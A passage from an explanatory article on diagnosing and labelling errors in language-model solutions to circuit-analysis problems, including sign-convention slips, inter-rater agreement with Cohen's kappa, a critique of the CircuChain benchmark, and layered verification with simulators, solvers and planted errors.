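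**Right magnitudes, wrong signs.** Suppose a model answers i1 = 1 A and i2 = 4 A, and a program detects that both magnitudes are right but both signs are reversed. The most likely explanation is that the model took both currents as anticlockwise. But a model that kept the clockwise directions and reversed the polarity of both sources would get the same answer. The potential of the middle node, v, distinguishes the two errors because it is 12 V if the model only changed the current directions and −12 V if it reversed the sources. Asking for v as well as the currents therefore makes this label more informative.

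To detect equations that were solved wrongly, the program solves the equations in the solution and compares the results with the solution's own numbers. For example, if both mesh equations are right and the solution gives i1 = 1 A, but SymPy gets −1 A from the same equations, the error is in the algebra.

**Equations that don't match the circuit.** The program substitutes the correct currents into each equation. If the solution defines both currents as clockwise and writes 6 i1 + 4 i2 = 10, the left side comes to −22, so the equation is wrong. If it defines i2 as anticlockwise, the correct currents are −1 A and 4 A, and the same equation holds. The program therefore has to use the solution's definitions and check separately whether they follow the problem. An incorrect equation can also hold by chance for one set of component values, so it is safer to repeat the test with several sets.

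The terms of a faulty equation can narrow the cause further. In another solution from Skelic and colleagues, GPT-4o wrote a loop equation containing only the source V1 and the resistors R1 and R3. No loop in that circuit contains only those three components, so the model had misunderstood the connections. If an equation has the right components but one wrong sign, the mistake is more likely to involve a direction or polarity.

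Other labels need a reader, either a person or an LLM judge. One such label is the use of a forbidden method. A program can check whether a solution's unknowns are mesh currents or node potentials, but this doesn't always show which method the model used, because many sound mesh solutions also include a node potential, and a model could solve the circuit by nodal analysis and add mesh equations afterwards. Another is an invented fact. A program can flag a resistor that isn't in the netlist, but it can't catch every false statement about the resistors that are. GPT-4o once described an amplifier input as effectively at ground, which is true of many common amplifier circuits but not of the one in the problem. A reader would need to know those common circuits to suspect that the statement came from them.

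### One wrong answer with two possible causes

Now suppose the model answers (7, −8). The magnitudes are wrong, so this isn't simply a reversed direction. At least two explanations fit.

**A sign slip in the shared-resistor term.** The model reads the circuit correctly and takes both currents as clockwise. For the shared resistor, however, it adds the two mesh currents instead of subtracting one from the other. Going clockwise around each loop, it writes:

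```
left:    10 − 2 i1 − 4(i1 + i2) = 0
right:   −4(i2 + i1) − 2 i2 − 20 = 0
```

**A misread source and a reversed current.** The model reads the 20 V source as upside down and defines i2 as anticlockwise. Both currents then flow down through the shared resistor, so adding them is correct. Going clockwise around each loop, it writes:

```
left:    10 − 2 i1 − 4(i1 + i2) = 0
right:   4(i1 + i2) + 2 i2 + 20 = 0
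```

Both pairs simplify to the same equations:

6 i1 + 4 i2 = 10

4 i1 + 6 i2 = −20

Multiplying the first equation by 3 and the second by 2 gives 18 i1 + 12 i2 = 30 and 8 i1 + 12 i2 = −40. Subtracting leaves 10 i1 = 70, so i1 = 7 A and i2 = −8 A.

An examiner can identify the cause from the loop equations as first written, but not from the numbers or the simplified equations. On a clockwise path, the right-hand source contributes −20 if the model read it correctly and +20 if it read it upside down. The examiner has to know the direction of the path, because going anticlockwise reverses every sign in the equation. With the misread source, an anticlockwise path gives −20 − 2 i2 − 4(i1 + i2) = 0, which has the same terms as the equation with the sign slip. If the solution gives neither the path nor the direction of i2, the right label is "cannot say".

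A follow-up question could still help distinguish the two explanations. Under both, the model gets −4 V for the middle node when it calculates from the left branch. When it calculates from the right branch, a sign slip gives 20 + 2 i2 = 4 V, which contradicts the first result, while a misread source gives −20 − 2 i2 = −4 V, which agrees with it.

Stage 5 also separates the two cases. Correcting the sign slip in both equations gives (−1, −4), so one label is enough. Correcting only the misread source gives (−1, 4). The sign of i2 is still wrong because the model also ignored the declared direction, so this case needs a second label.

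### First causes, consequences and second errors

A workable rule is to label a later step as an error only if it would be wrong even with correct inputs from earlier steps. If a model wrongly gets i1 = 7 A and then calculates that the left resistor dissipates 2 × 7² = 98 W, the power needs no separate label, because the only mistake is in the current.

Some solutions contain independent errors, so the examiner has to choose between one label and several. With one label per failure, the counts add up to the number of failures, which makes it easy to compare models, but every error after the first disappears from the record. With several labels, the counts can exceed the number of failures. For the 17 problems that Gemini 2.5 Pro got wrong with a single prompt, Chen and colleagues list 18 causes:

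| Cause | Problems |
|---|---|
| Source polarity misread | 6 |
| Wrong current direction | 5 |
| Faulty circuit analysis | 5 |
| Connections misread | 2 |

One problem had both a misread polarity and faulty analysis. Error types also overlap in the results from Skelic and colleagues. On questions with a netlist, 58.5% of GPT-4o's answers had a reasoning error, 7.1% a mathematical error and 1.3% a formatting error. These add up to 66.9%, but only 63.5% of the answers had any error, so some had more than one type.

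One error can also hide another. After Chen and colleagues improved the reading of source polarity, Gemini failed three problems for a different listed reason than before. Two had been polarity errors, and of these, one now failed because of a current direction and the other because of the connections. The third changed from faulty analysis to a wrong current direction. Removing the first error may have exposed a second that was already there, or Gemini may have made a different mistake on the new run. Repeating the original test several times would help distinguish these explanations.

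A larger experiment, on models predicting the output of Python programs, tested whether the label "computation error" identified the whole problem. The researchers took 439 failures they had given this label. For each one, they calculated the correct value with a short program, gave the model this value and its own reasoning up to the error, and asked it to continue. The model then reached the right answer in 258 cases (59%). In the rest, it sometimes failed to use the value or made another mistake later. The labels were often right about the first error, but correcting that error was often not enough to produce the right answer.

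### Lists made for different purposes

The categories in a taxonomy reflect what its makers wanted to fix. Chen and colleagues were deciding which part of their system to improve, so it made sense to give misread polarity a separate category because it was the most common cause of failure and cropping could fix it.

For the failures that remained after human help, they used a different list. Among the 24 failures with hand-drawn diagrams, it gave these counts:

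| Type | Meaning | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit recognition | The diagram was misread, and the solution and simulation agreed on a wrong answer | 11 |
| Circuit understanding | The diagram was read correctly but misinterpreted while solving | 6 |
| Reasoning | The equations or the logic were wrong | 4 |
| Curve recognition | A value was misread from a plotted curve | 2 |
| Arithmetic | The equations were right but solved wrongly | 1 |

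The two lists divide the same mistakes differently. The first puts all wrong current directions in one category. The second counts them as recognition errors if Gemini misread the arrow, and as understanding errors if Gemini read the arrow correctly but later assigned the wrong direction to the current in a branch. The first list's counts for current directions therefore can't be compared with any single row of the second.

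Categories can be hard to apply even with written definitions. On the printed diagrams, only one remaining failure didn't come from a misread diagram, and it was on the problem with three complex mesh equations. Chen and colleagues attribute it to the difficulty of solving those equations, which suggests an arithmetic error, but their table counts it as a reasoning error. A program could check this by solving the equations Gemini wrote. If the solution gives the correct currents, the error was in the arithmetic.

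Skelic and colleagues wanted to know whether GPT-4o understood circuits. Their "reasoning" category covers all errors except those in mathematics and formatting, and it includes two narrower types, misunderstood connections (36.2% of answers to questions with a netlist) and misunderstood directions (4.1%). They describe direction errors in one place as a kind of connection error, which makes the combined rate 36.2%, and in another as a separate type, which makes it up to 40.3%. They have no category for a model that understands the circuit but disobeys an instruction, unless the instruction is about the answer's format.

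#### SymDiag's error types and model size

Cui and colleagues designed SymDiag's labels to apply to any subject and to guide repairs. There are seven:

- a missing premise
- an invalid inference
- a neglected constraint, such as a sign, a unit or a special case
- a misused or invented rule
- an arithmetic or algebra error
- a confusion between types or entities
- a translation error, which is the fault of the checker

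Along with the label, the system records whether the error affects later steps. It asks the model to change only the faulty step if the error is an isolated algebra slip. If an early missing premise affects later steps, it asks the model to rewrite everything from that point onward.

These categories overlap too. For example, dividing by x without ruling out zero is both a neglected constraint and an invalid inference. A precedence rule, such as "use the most specific label that fits", would keep two people from classifying the same mistake differently.

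Cui and colleagues used the labels to compare four models. The two smallest, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 1.7B, often made arithmetic errors and left out premises. The largest, GPT-OSS-20B, made relatively few arithmetic errors, and more of its failures involved invented rules or confused types. The researchers conclude that stronger abstraction may also increase the risk of unjustified generalisation.

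The comparison is weaker than it looks, because it gives each type of error as a share of that model's errors. Here is an invented example with 100 problems per model:

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| All errors | 60 | 20 |
| Arithmetic errors | 30 (50%) | 4 (20%) |
| Invented rules | 6 (10%) | 5 (25%) |

The large model invents fewer rules than the small one, but invented rules make up more than twice the share of its errors. Cui and colleagues would have to report errors per problem to show that the risk of inventing rules grows with model size. Their hand-checked labels also cover only whether each chain of thought was faithful, so they can't be used to check whether SymDiag named the right type of error.

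#### Categories taken from the failures themselves

The researchers who studied Python programs let the categories emerge from the data. In December 2025, they reported results for four models on 427 short programs with 12 inputs each. For each wrong output on a valid input, annotators marked the program statement where the model's reasoning first departed from the real execution, and separately recorded why the reasoning as a whole went wrong. They then grouped similar reasons into nine categories:

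- computation errors
- indexing errors, such as reading the wrong item in a list
- control-flow errors, such as misjudging when a loop ends
- skipped statements
- a misreported final output
- a misread input
- a misunderstood built-in function
- hallucination
- a failure to verify facts or follow the logic

Nearly half of the failures on valid inputs were computation errors. This taxonomy helps in choosing tools, because a calculator addresses computation errors, and running a built-in function removes the need to guess what it does. The taxonomy would apply only partly to circuits. Arithmetic slips and misread inputs occur in both fields, but the taxonomy has no category for sign-convention errors.

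Computation errors and hallucinations can be hard to tell apart in the text. A model that gives a wrong value for a very large number may have miscalculated it or made it up without calculating. Unless the model shows its working, an annotator has to guess which.

*Reasoning Jury* (2026) automates the grouping by giving a language model the current taxonomy and a new batch of defects. The model must keep every existing category and may add one only when a defect fits none of them. The final taxonomy had 8 categories and 56 subcategories, including one for reversing the direction of an inequality. The method can find kinds of error that nobody anticipated, but it never removes or merges categories, so a poor one from an early batch remains permanently.

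No list of error types covers every failure. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) used seven categories designed to sort people's errors in working out a rule from examples, yet 22.3% of the wrong attempts were unclassifiable. Without a "cannot say" label, a rater would have had to force these attempts into categories that didn't fit.

### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

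If a label depends on judgement, a second rater should label the same failures independently. Cohen's kappa then measures how far the two agree beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters sort 100 failures into three kinds. In this invented example, rows give the first rater's labels and columns give the second's:

| | Sign convention | Equation setup | Calculation | Total |
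|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign convention | 36 | 2 | 2 | 40 |
| Equation setup | 2 | 16 | 12 | 30 |
| Calculation | 2 | 12 | 16 | 30 |
| Total | 40 | 30 | 30 | 100 |

The raters agree on 36 + 16 + 16 = 68 failures. To find the chance agreement, multiply the two raters' shares for each label and add the results: 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.34. Then

κ = (0.68 − 0.34) / (1 − 0.34) = 0.52.

Most of the disagreements are between setup and calculation. Merging those two as "mistakes in the physics or mathematics" removes 24 disagreements. The raters then agree on 92 failures, the chance agreement is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, and kappa rises to 0.40/0.48 = 0.83. The raters can tell a disobeyed convention from a mistake in the work, but they often can't tell whether the mistake was in setup or calculation. Ravishankara's audit found a smaller rise of the same kind. *Cohen's Kappa is a Weighted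 Average* (Warrens, 2011) mentions easily confused categories as a reason for merging.

A different merger can lower kappa. If sign and setup errors form one group and calculation errors the other, raw agreement rises from 68% to 72%, but chance agreement rises to 0.58 and kappa falls to 0.14/0.42 = 0.33. *Cohen's kappa can always be increased and decreased by combining categories* (Warrens, 2010) states the general result in its title. An examiner should therefore choose the groups before seeing the labels, and also report kappa for the original categories.

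The three-label value is in fact an average. Separating each label in turn from the other two gives kappas of 0.83 for sign convention, 0.33 for setup and 0.33 for calculation. Weighting each by its chance disagreement (0.48, 0.42 and 0.42) gives

(0.48 × 0.83 + 0.42 × 0.33 + 0.42 × 0.33) / 1.32 = 0.52.

A middling overall kappa can result from one reliable label and two unreliable ones, so kappa is worth reporting separately for each label. The ordinary formula also assumes one label per failure. If raters may assign several, an examiner can still calculate kappa for each label by treating it as a yes-or-no question.

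Kappa can be low despite high agreement when nearly all failures are of one kind. Suppose two raters each label 95 of 100 failures as sign errors and give the other five a second label, but never give that second label to the same failure. They agree on 90% of the failures, but chance agreement is 90.5%, so kappa is slightly below zero.

A high kappa doesn't prove that the labels are right, because two language models may tend to pick the same wrong step. Planted errors can test the accuracy of the labels as well as the rate of false acceptances. The examiner reverses a source in some correct solutions and the direction of a current in others, carries each change through to the answer, and counts how often each rater identifies the change.

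## A case examined: the CircuChain benchmark

CircuChain combines several methods from the earlier sections. Two programs compute its reference answers, a numeric test grades the models, and a language model sorts the failures into kinds of error. Ravishankara built the benchmark to separate competence (solving a circuit correctly) from compliance (following the problem's conventions). In the main result, GPT-5 failed 34 of 100 tasks, and the language model judge classified every failure as a compliance error. If the judge was right, stronger models will still need a separate check on their sign conventions. But several features of the benchmark could produce similar numbers even if the models followed the conventions.

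### The problems

Ravishankara wrote ten problems by hand for each of five types of circuit:

- a three-loop circuit in which two loops share a source, so a solver has to write one voltage-law equation around both (a supermesh)
- a T-network, which has the layout of the two-loop circuit, with two opposing sources and a shared branch
- a Wheatstone bridge, which joins the midpoints of two voltage dividers
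- a ladder, which repeats the same section of resistors
- a circuit with a dependent source, whose voltage is a multiple of another voltage in the circuit

Each of the 50 problems appears twice, once with instructions to use mesh analysis and once with instructions to use nodal analysis, for a total of 100 tasks per model. A task typically asks for three mesh currents and two node voltages. The circuits are described only in text, so models can't fail by misreading a diagram. A fixed block in the prompt sets the conventions: mesh currents run clockwise unless the problem specifies otherwise, potentials are relative to the declared ground, and the passive sign convention applies.

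Of the 100 tasks, 52 are ordinary and 48 are traps, in which the correct answer goes against textbook expectations. In some traps, the source that a solver would expect to dominate is the weaker one. In the two-loop circuit, for example, 20 V on the left and 10 V on the right would give clockwise currents of +4 A and +1 A, but the trap swaps the voltages, which changes the currents to −1 A and −4 A. Other traps use extreme resistance ratios or give a dependent source a high gain.

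### Grading and labels

The two reference solvers (ngspice and a Python program) and the numeric test deal only with final values. GPT-5, acting as the judge, is the only part of the pipeline that reads the steps, and it reads only failed solutions. It receives the problem, the solution and the correct values, with instructions not to solve the circuit itself. It then picks exactly one label:

| Label | Meaning | Group |
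|---|---|---|
| Sign convention | The magnitude is right but the sign is wrong | Compliance |
| Method violation | The solution uses mesh analysis instead of nodal analysis, or the reverse | Compliance |
| Physics setup | The Kirchhoff equations are wrong | Competence |
| Calculation | The equations are right but the algebra or arithmetic is wrong | Competence |
| Hallucination | The solution invents components or values, or is unfinished | Competence |

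The method label can't explain a failure by itself. Mesh and nodal analysis give the same currents and voltages, so a model that uses the wrong method correctly still passes. If it fails, it must have made another mistake, which the single label doesn't record.

The sign label describes a symptom. Misreading the polarity of both sources produces it too, without breaking any convention.

### What Ravishankara found

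Ravishankara submitted the paper on 29 January 2026, and its newest model dates from November 2025. Each model attempted every task once.

| Model | Released | Accuracy (95% interval) | Compliance errors | Competence errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 66% (56–75%) | 34 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 65% (55–74%) | 7 | 28 |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 57% (47–66%) | 31 | 12 |
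| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 10% (6–17%) | 1 | 89 |
| GPT-4o Mini | July 2024 | 3% (1–9%) | 1 | 96 |

Accuracy varied widely between types of circuit, with 20 tasks of each type per model:

| Circuit | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | o4-mini | GPT-4o | GPT-4o Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supermesh | 85% | 60% | 60% | 0% | 5% |
| T-network | 30% | 50% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Bridge | 50% | 45% | 65% | 0% | 0% |
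| Ladder | 100% | 95% | 80% | 20% | 10% |
| Dependent source | 65% | 75% | 60% | 30% | 0% |

Ravishankara sees a trade-off between competence and compliance. Across the five models, compliance errors fall from 34 to 1 as competence errors rise from 0 to 96. Ravishankara suggests that capable models develop strong expectations about how a solution should look, which can override an unusual instruction, and calls this "convention blindness". Ravishankara presents the trade-off as an observation and doesn't claim to have shown its cause, but says it matters because a tutoring program that silently reverses a current could mislead a student who followed the instructions, and a reversed sign in a control system can turn negative feedback into positive feedback.

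Those warnings hold regardless of what caused the errors. The claim that stronger models comply less needs more support, because it depends on how the benchmark counts errors.

### The effect of allowing one label

When a model makes many competence errors, few tasks remain that can reveal its compliance errors. Even if GPT-4o also reversed a current in half of the 89 tasks where it made a competence error, the judge could have given all 89 a competence label. A sign label also requires the right magnitude, which GPT-4o rarely reached.

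Leaving out the tasks with a competence error gives a fairer comparison:

| Model | Tasks without a competence error | Compliance errors | Rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100 | 34 | 34% (25–44%) |
| o4-mini | 88 | 31 | 35% (26–46%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 72 | 7 | 10% (5–19%) |
| GPT-4o | 11 | 1 | 9% (2–38%) |
| GPT-4o Mini | 4 | 1 | 25% (5–70%) |

The two weakest models have too few usable tasks to show whether they comply better than GPT-5. GPT-4o's tasks were also unusually easy. All ten it passed involved ladders or dependent sources, and GPT-5 made no errors on ladders either.

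Among the other three, compliance doesn't follow overall accuracy. Opus was about as accurate as GPT-5 but had a much lower compliance error rate. GPT-5 and o4-mini had the same compliance error rate, although o4-mini was less accurate. Both are OpenAI reasoning models, so their difference from Opus may come from how each developer trains its models. Five models are too few to separate that explanation from a general effect of capability.

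The labeling method also creates part of the trade-off between compliance and competence. GPT-5 failed 34 tasks and Opus failed 35, and each failure gets only one label, so the model with more compliance errors must have fewer competence errors. The different splits may reflect a real difference between GPT-5 and Opus, but they don't show that improving one ability weakens the other.

### What the traps test

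The paper's abstract connects GPT-5's convention errors to the traps. GPT-5 failed 18 of 48 traps (37.5%) and 16 of 52 ordinary tasks (30.8%), and every failure received a compliance label. Nearly half of its supposed convention errors were therefore on ordinary tasks. The gap in failure rates is 6.7 percentage points, with an approximate 95% interval from −12 to +25 points. This interval is probably too narrow, because it treats the mesh and nodal versions of a problem as independent. Estimating the gap to within 5 points would take about 700 tasks of each kind.

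The other models don't show a clear effect of the traps on compliance either. Opus did better on traps than on ordinary tasks (69% compared with 62%). GPT-4o had the largest drop, from 15% to 4%, but nearly all its failures were competence errors, so the traps may have been harder circuits for it.

The paper's introduction describes the traps as reversals of current directions, polarity assignments or node labels. The method section instead describes changes to component values and source orientations, with the conventions stated in the prompt. The limitations section calls the traps "parameter-based" and leaves explicit polarity flips and other reference nodes to future work. If the method and limitations sections are accurate, the traps mostly test whether a model can accept an unexpected answer, such as a negative current, and don't test whether it can switch from clockwise to anticlockwise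 currents on request.

The descriptions of the pairing also conflict. A note about the released files lists 50 base circuits, each with an ordinary and a trap version, making 100 prompts. The method section instead describes 50 problems, each posed with two methods. The reported split of 52 ordinary and 48 trap prompts fits the second description, with 26 ordinary problems and 24 traps. Complete pairs would give 50 prompts of each kind. Without matched pairs, the gap between ordinary tasks and traps may partly reflect differences in difficulty.

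### The judge and its audit

GPT-5 judged its own failed solutions as well as the other models', and it found no wrong equations, arithmetic slips or invented components in its own 34. Those verdicts may be accurate, but a model that missed a mistake while solving a circuit may miss it again while judging, and the instruction not to solve the circuit makes that more likely. GPT-5 showed little sign of favouring its own work on Hard2Verify, a benchmark of olympiad proofs, so self-preference is only a possibility here.

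To test the labels, Ravishankara had Claude 3.5 Sonnet classify a random sample of 50 failures. The two judges agreed on 72% of the labels (Cohen's kappa 0.53) and on 80% of the groups (0.57), so they disagreed on the label for 14 failures and on the group for 10. This means 10 of the 14 disagreements were about whether the error was one of compliance or competence, which is the distinction the main conclusion depends on. That contradicts the paper's claim that most disagreements were between neighbouring labels, such as setup and calculation, and so don't affect the main conclusion.

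The five models had 299 failures in total. If the sample was drawn evenly from these, it would include about 31 failures from GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini but only about six from GPT-5, which is too few to check the labels behind the main result.

The agreement figures also raise doubts about the weaker models' results. If the sample had the same mix of labels as all 299 failures, GPT-5 would have given about 12 of the 50 a compliance label. Claude would have had to give about 22 for the judges to agree on 80% of the groups with a kappa of 0.57. Essentially all ten disagreements would then be failures that GPT-5 blamed on competence and Claude blamed on compliance. Most competence labels went to the two weakest models, so those models may have broken more conventions than the results show. But the sample may instead have contained more compliance errors than average. The agreement figures would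 be the same if, for example, each judge gave 18 compliance labels. A table of both judges' labels would show which explanation is right.

### Why the T-network might be so hard

GPT-5 solved every ladder but only 30% of the T-networks, although a T-network has two meshes and needs only two equations. The T-networks and bridges account for 24 of its 34 failures. One possible reason is that GPT-5 draws each current flowing out of the positive terminal of its source, as textbooks often do. This habit conflicts with the instructions. In a T-network with a source at each end, it makes the right-hand current anticlockwise, so the model would get that current's sign wrong in both ordinary tasks and traps. This would support Ravishankara's view that GPT-5 ignores conventions, but not the idea that the traps cause it to do so.

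The wording of the problems could also be responsible. "Clockwise" has no meaning in a netlist until someone draws the circuit. If a reader draws the two-loop circuit mirrored, with the 10 V source on the right, clockwise current flows down through that source instead of up. Both mesh currents change sign, but their magnitudes and the node voltage stay the same. A problem can avoid this ambiguity by specifying which loop is on the left and which end of each source is at the top.

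A fault in the reference answer could also look similar if the grader stored a simulator's source current without converting its sign. Ravishankara's second solver should catch this if it calculates the mesh currents independently.

For the two-loop circuit, each explanation gives a different pair of answers:

| Explanation | Model's i1, i2 | Reference i1, i2 |
|---|---|---|
| The model draws each current out of its source's positive terminal | −1 A, +4 A | −1 A, −4 A |
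| The model pictures the circuit as a mirror image | +1 A, +4 A | −1 A, −4 A |
| The reference has an unconverted source current | −1 A, −4 A | +1 A, −4 A |

The middle node is at 12 V in every case, and the magnitudes are all correct. A judge that follows the definition of the sign label would therefore classify all three as convention errors, although the model violated an instruction only in the first.

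GPT-5 failed 14 of the 50 nodal tasks, compared with 20 of the 50 mesh tasks. A potential measured from a declared ground has only one correct sign, so a sign-convention error in a nodal task should appear in one of the requested currents. If the potentials are wrong, the sign-convention label is doubtful.

### Evidence from other tests

Other researchers have found signs of a conflict between reasoning and obedience. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) added instructions such as "use no commas" to 420 mathematics problems. Programs scored correctness and obedience separately, so a wrong answer could still count as obedient. Training a 7-billion-parameter model for reasoning raised its average mathematics score from 14% to 33%, but the share of answers that obeyed every instruction fell from 16% to 8%.

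Across the 23 models that Fu and colleagues tested, stronger models tended to follow instructions more often. The seven that solved the most problems without added instructions followed every instruction in 38% to 51% of their answers when instructions were added, compared with 8% to 28% for the seven that solved the fewest. Reasoning training can still make a particular model follow instructions less often. The instructions were mostly about format and wording, and breaking them didn't affect the mathematics.

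Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, came closer to CircuChain's question by changing a condition in familiar mathematics problems and puzzles. In one puzzle, a pair of rabbits was "permanently infertile", but a reasoning model treated the infertility as temporary and applied the usual Fibonacci sequence. To separate misunderstanding from stubbornness, the team used a language model to judge whether each solution showed an understanding of the changed conditions, and calculated accuracy only for the solutions that did. On the altered competition problems, accuracy was 59% for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and 49% for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model built on the same base. The difference is uncertain because each figure has a reported margin of about 7 to 8 points, but an easier set of problems showed a gap in the same direction.

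A wrong sign can also be a plain mistake. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* describes a test in which ten models did matrix calculations. Judges traced 1,156 failures to their first wrong step, and 270 of these were sign errors. Many came from losing track of the alternating plus and minus signs in a determinant. No user had set an unusual sign convention, so the errors can't be failures to follow one. The four weakest models made 82% of the sign errors, and Gemini 3.1 Pro made none. To check the judges' labels, people labelled 593 of the failures and agreed with the judges on 92.6%, which makes these labels better supported than CircuChain's.

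No replication of CircuChain with newer models seems to exist as of December 2026. *Razavi-Bench* (Zhang, Toomey and Jang, 2026) cites CircuChain as a test that inverts the usual sign conventions, but uses its own set of 50 questions about analog circuits. The best score on these questions rose from 29% for models released in May 2024 to 98% by November 2026. Some questions show a circuit that resembles a textbook one but has a different type of transistor. Many models identify it as the textbook circuit and get the answer wrong, while the strongest almost never do. In this test, more capable models rely less on familiar patterns, but the test concerns the circuit in the drawing rather than an arbitrary choice of current direction.

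*CircuitReason-1k* (Yang, An and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 1,000 textbook problems, after rewriting the questions to state the requested quantity and its reference direction. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 87% of the direct-current problems. In one inspected failure, a model gave an intermediate current of 1 A instead of the requested current, which was 3 A flowing down through a shared resistor. None of CircuChain's five labels clearly fits a model that reports the wrong quantity.

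Yang and colleagues also provide evidence in favour of fixed rules. They compared their scoring program with two language-model checks on 420 decisions. The program was right in all 22 disagreements.

### Rule-based checks that would settle the question

Ravishankara's paper links to an anonymised bundle with the problems, netlists, simulation results, raw model responses and grading code. The following checks could use those responses:

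1. **Compare wrong answers across models.** If GPT-5, Opus and o4-mini all give the same "wrong" values for a task, its wording and reference need checking before anyone blames the models.
2. **Reverse the currents.** Three mesh currents have seven possible combinations of reversals. A program can test whether any of them makes every current correct while the node voltages are already right. If none does, a reversed direction can't be the whole explanation.
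3. **Check the equations.** The substitution test from the previous section shows whether each equation holds under the solution's own current directions. If the equations hold but the directions differ from the problem's, the error is one of compliance. If the equations fail, it is one of competence.

The equation check should cover every solution, including those that passed, and record compliance and competence separately. GPT-4o could then receive both marks for the same task. *Validation of Symbolic Expressions in Circuit Analysis E-Learning* (Weyten, Rombouts and colleagues, 2011) describes a similar check for students, a program that validates the circuit equations in their intermediate steps. Language models write less predictably than students filling in a web form, so a person would still need to check how the program extracted the equations and definitions.

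Testing compliance directly requires new model runs. The examiner would pose each circuit twice, changing only the required current direction from clockwise to anticlockwise. For the two-loop circuit, the correct answers would be (−1 A, −4 A) for clockwise and (+1 A, +4 A) for anticlockwise. A model that follows the instruction would reverse both signs between versions, while one that always uses the same direction would give the same answer twice.

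This also works for models that can't solve the circuit. A model that answers (7 A, 8 A) and then (−7 A, −8 A) got the physics wrong but followed the change of direction. Models sometimes change their answers between identical runs, so the examiner should repeat each version several times before attributing a change of sign to the instruction.

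## Combining the checks and acting on their verdicts

An examiner with several checkers has to decide which to run first and what to record when none of them can judge a step. It makes sense to start with the checks that cost least and give exact results:

1. **Exact checks on the answer.** A program confirms that the solution gives every requested quantity and compares each with the reference. Without a reference, it can still test conditions that every correct answer meets. In the two-loop circuit, the power from the sources must equal the power the resistors dissipate:

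   10 i1 − 20 i2 = 2 i1² + 4(i1 − i2)² + 2 i2²

In the power balance test, the correct currents, −1 A and −4 A, give 70 W on both sides. Changing i1 to +1 A gives 90 W and 134 W, so that answer is wrong. Two currents of zero also balance, so this test can reject an answer but can't confirm one. If there is no reference answer, or the model's answer contradicts the reference, the examiner next runs ngspice on a netlist that the tested model didn't write. A symbolic solver then tests every step that has a translation into formulas, using premises from the problem. An LLM judge or process reward model reads only the remaining steps, and any step that still has no verdict is labeled "not checked".

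| Stage | Can rule out | Can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Exact checks | Missing quantities, wrong values and wrong signs | Wrong steps behind a right answer, or a faulty reference |
| Simulation | Algebra mistakes that change the answer | A misreading in both netlist and solution, wrong steps whose errors cancel, or a forbidden method |
| Step entailment | Steps that don't follow from the premises, even if their errors cancel | False premises, irrelevant steps, or a silent correction in translation |
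| Model judge | Nothing with certainty, but it can flag omissions and unjustified choices | Errors that the judge overlooks |
| Not checked | Nothing | Any error |

An examiner who only needs to accept or reject a solution can stop at the first confirmed failure, but finding the cause requires the later stages too. If a judge approves a step that Z3 rejected, the examiner should check the translation instead of choosing one verdict over the other.

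The "not checked" label means a checker doesn't have to guess when it has no basis for a verdict. Suppose a solution to the two-loop circuit includes a remark that the current would slowly warm the 10 V source. The problem contains no information about heat, so no checker can judge the remark. If no later step uses it, the solution can still pass with the remark listed as unchecked. If the answer depended on it, a human would need to review the solution.

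Each added check also wrongly rejects some good solutions. If four checks each independently reject 5% of good solutions, a rule that solutions must pass all four will reject 1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 18.5% of the good ones.

### When two checks share a mistake

If two checks each miss 10% of wrong answers and their misses are independent, only 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of wrong answers get past both.

Now suppose that a misread diagram causes 8% of the wrong answers, and both checks rely on that reading. Out of 1,000 wrong answers, both checks miss these 80, and each check also misses 20 of the other 920. If those additional misses are independent, both checks miss about 20 × 20/920 = 0.4 of the 920. The joint miss rate is therefore just over 8%, about eight times the 1% rate for independent checks.

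A third check that relies on the same reading of the diagram would still miss the 80 misreadings. For example, if the 20 V source is read with its polarity reversed, the solution gives 7 A and 8 A, a netlist with the same mistake gives the same currents, and the power test balances at 230 W. A person who redraws the circuit from the original diagram and notices three-quarters of the misreadings would reduce the number missed from 80 to 20. On Chen and colleagues' first textbook, the only wrong answer that passed their ngspice comparison came from a misreading shared by the solution and the netlist.

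Running a second solver gives little protection against bad input. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer*, ran 31,588 reasoning steps through Z3 and three other solvers. No solver contradicted Z3, although one left 1,240 steps undecided. All four had the same 654 failures, nearly all because a formula was unreadable or a step cited a premise that didn't exist. The agreement is good evidence that Z3 computed correctly, but it doesn't show that the formulas expressed the intended meaning.

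### Measuring misses with planted errors

The joint miss rate is hard to calculate from separate figures for each check, so it is better to measure the whole process by planting errors in correct solutions and counting how many pass every stage. False rejections can be measured similarly, by making harmless changes, such as rewriting a mesh solution in nodal form, and counting how many of the changed solutions are rejected. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, tests its verifier by making both kinds of change to action sequences known to be correct.

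If no planted error passes, the miss rate may still be above zero. With a true miss rate of p, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. With no misses, 100 trials give an upper limit of about 3%, and about 300 trials give a limit of 1%. A single miss raises the limit to about 4.7/n. These limits require independent trials, and 100 errors made from one template are equivalent to far fewer than 100 independent trials.

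The limit applies only to the kind of error that the examiner planted. An error planted in the written solution doesn't change the netlist, so ngspice will nearly always expose it. To test for shared misreadings, the examiner must change the circuit description that both the solution and the netlist use. Suppose none of 60 errors planted in solutions passes, which puts the upper limit on the miss rate for such errors at 5%, but every shared misreading passes. If shared misreadings cause 8% of wrong answers, the upper limit on the overall miss rate is 0.92 × 5% + 8% = 12.6%.

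### Repair after a failed check

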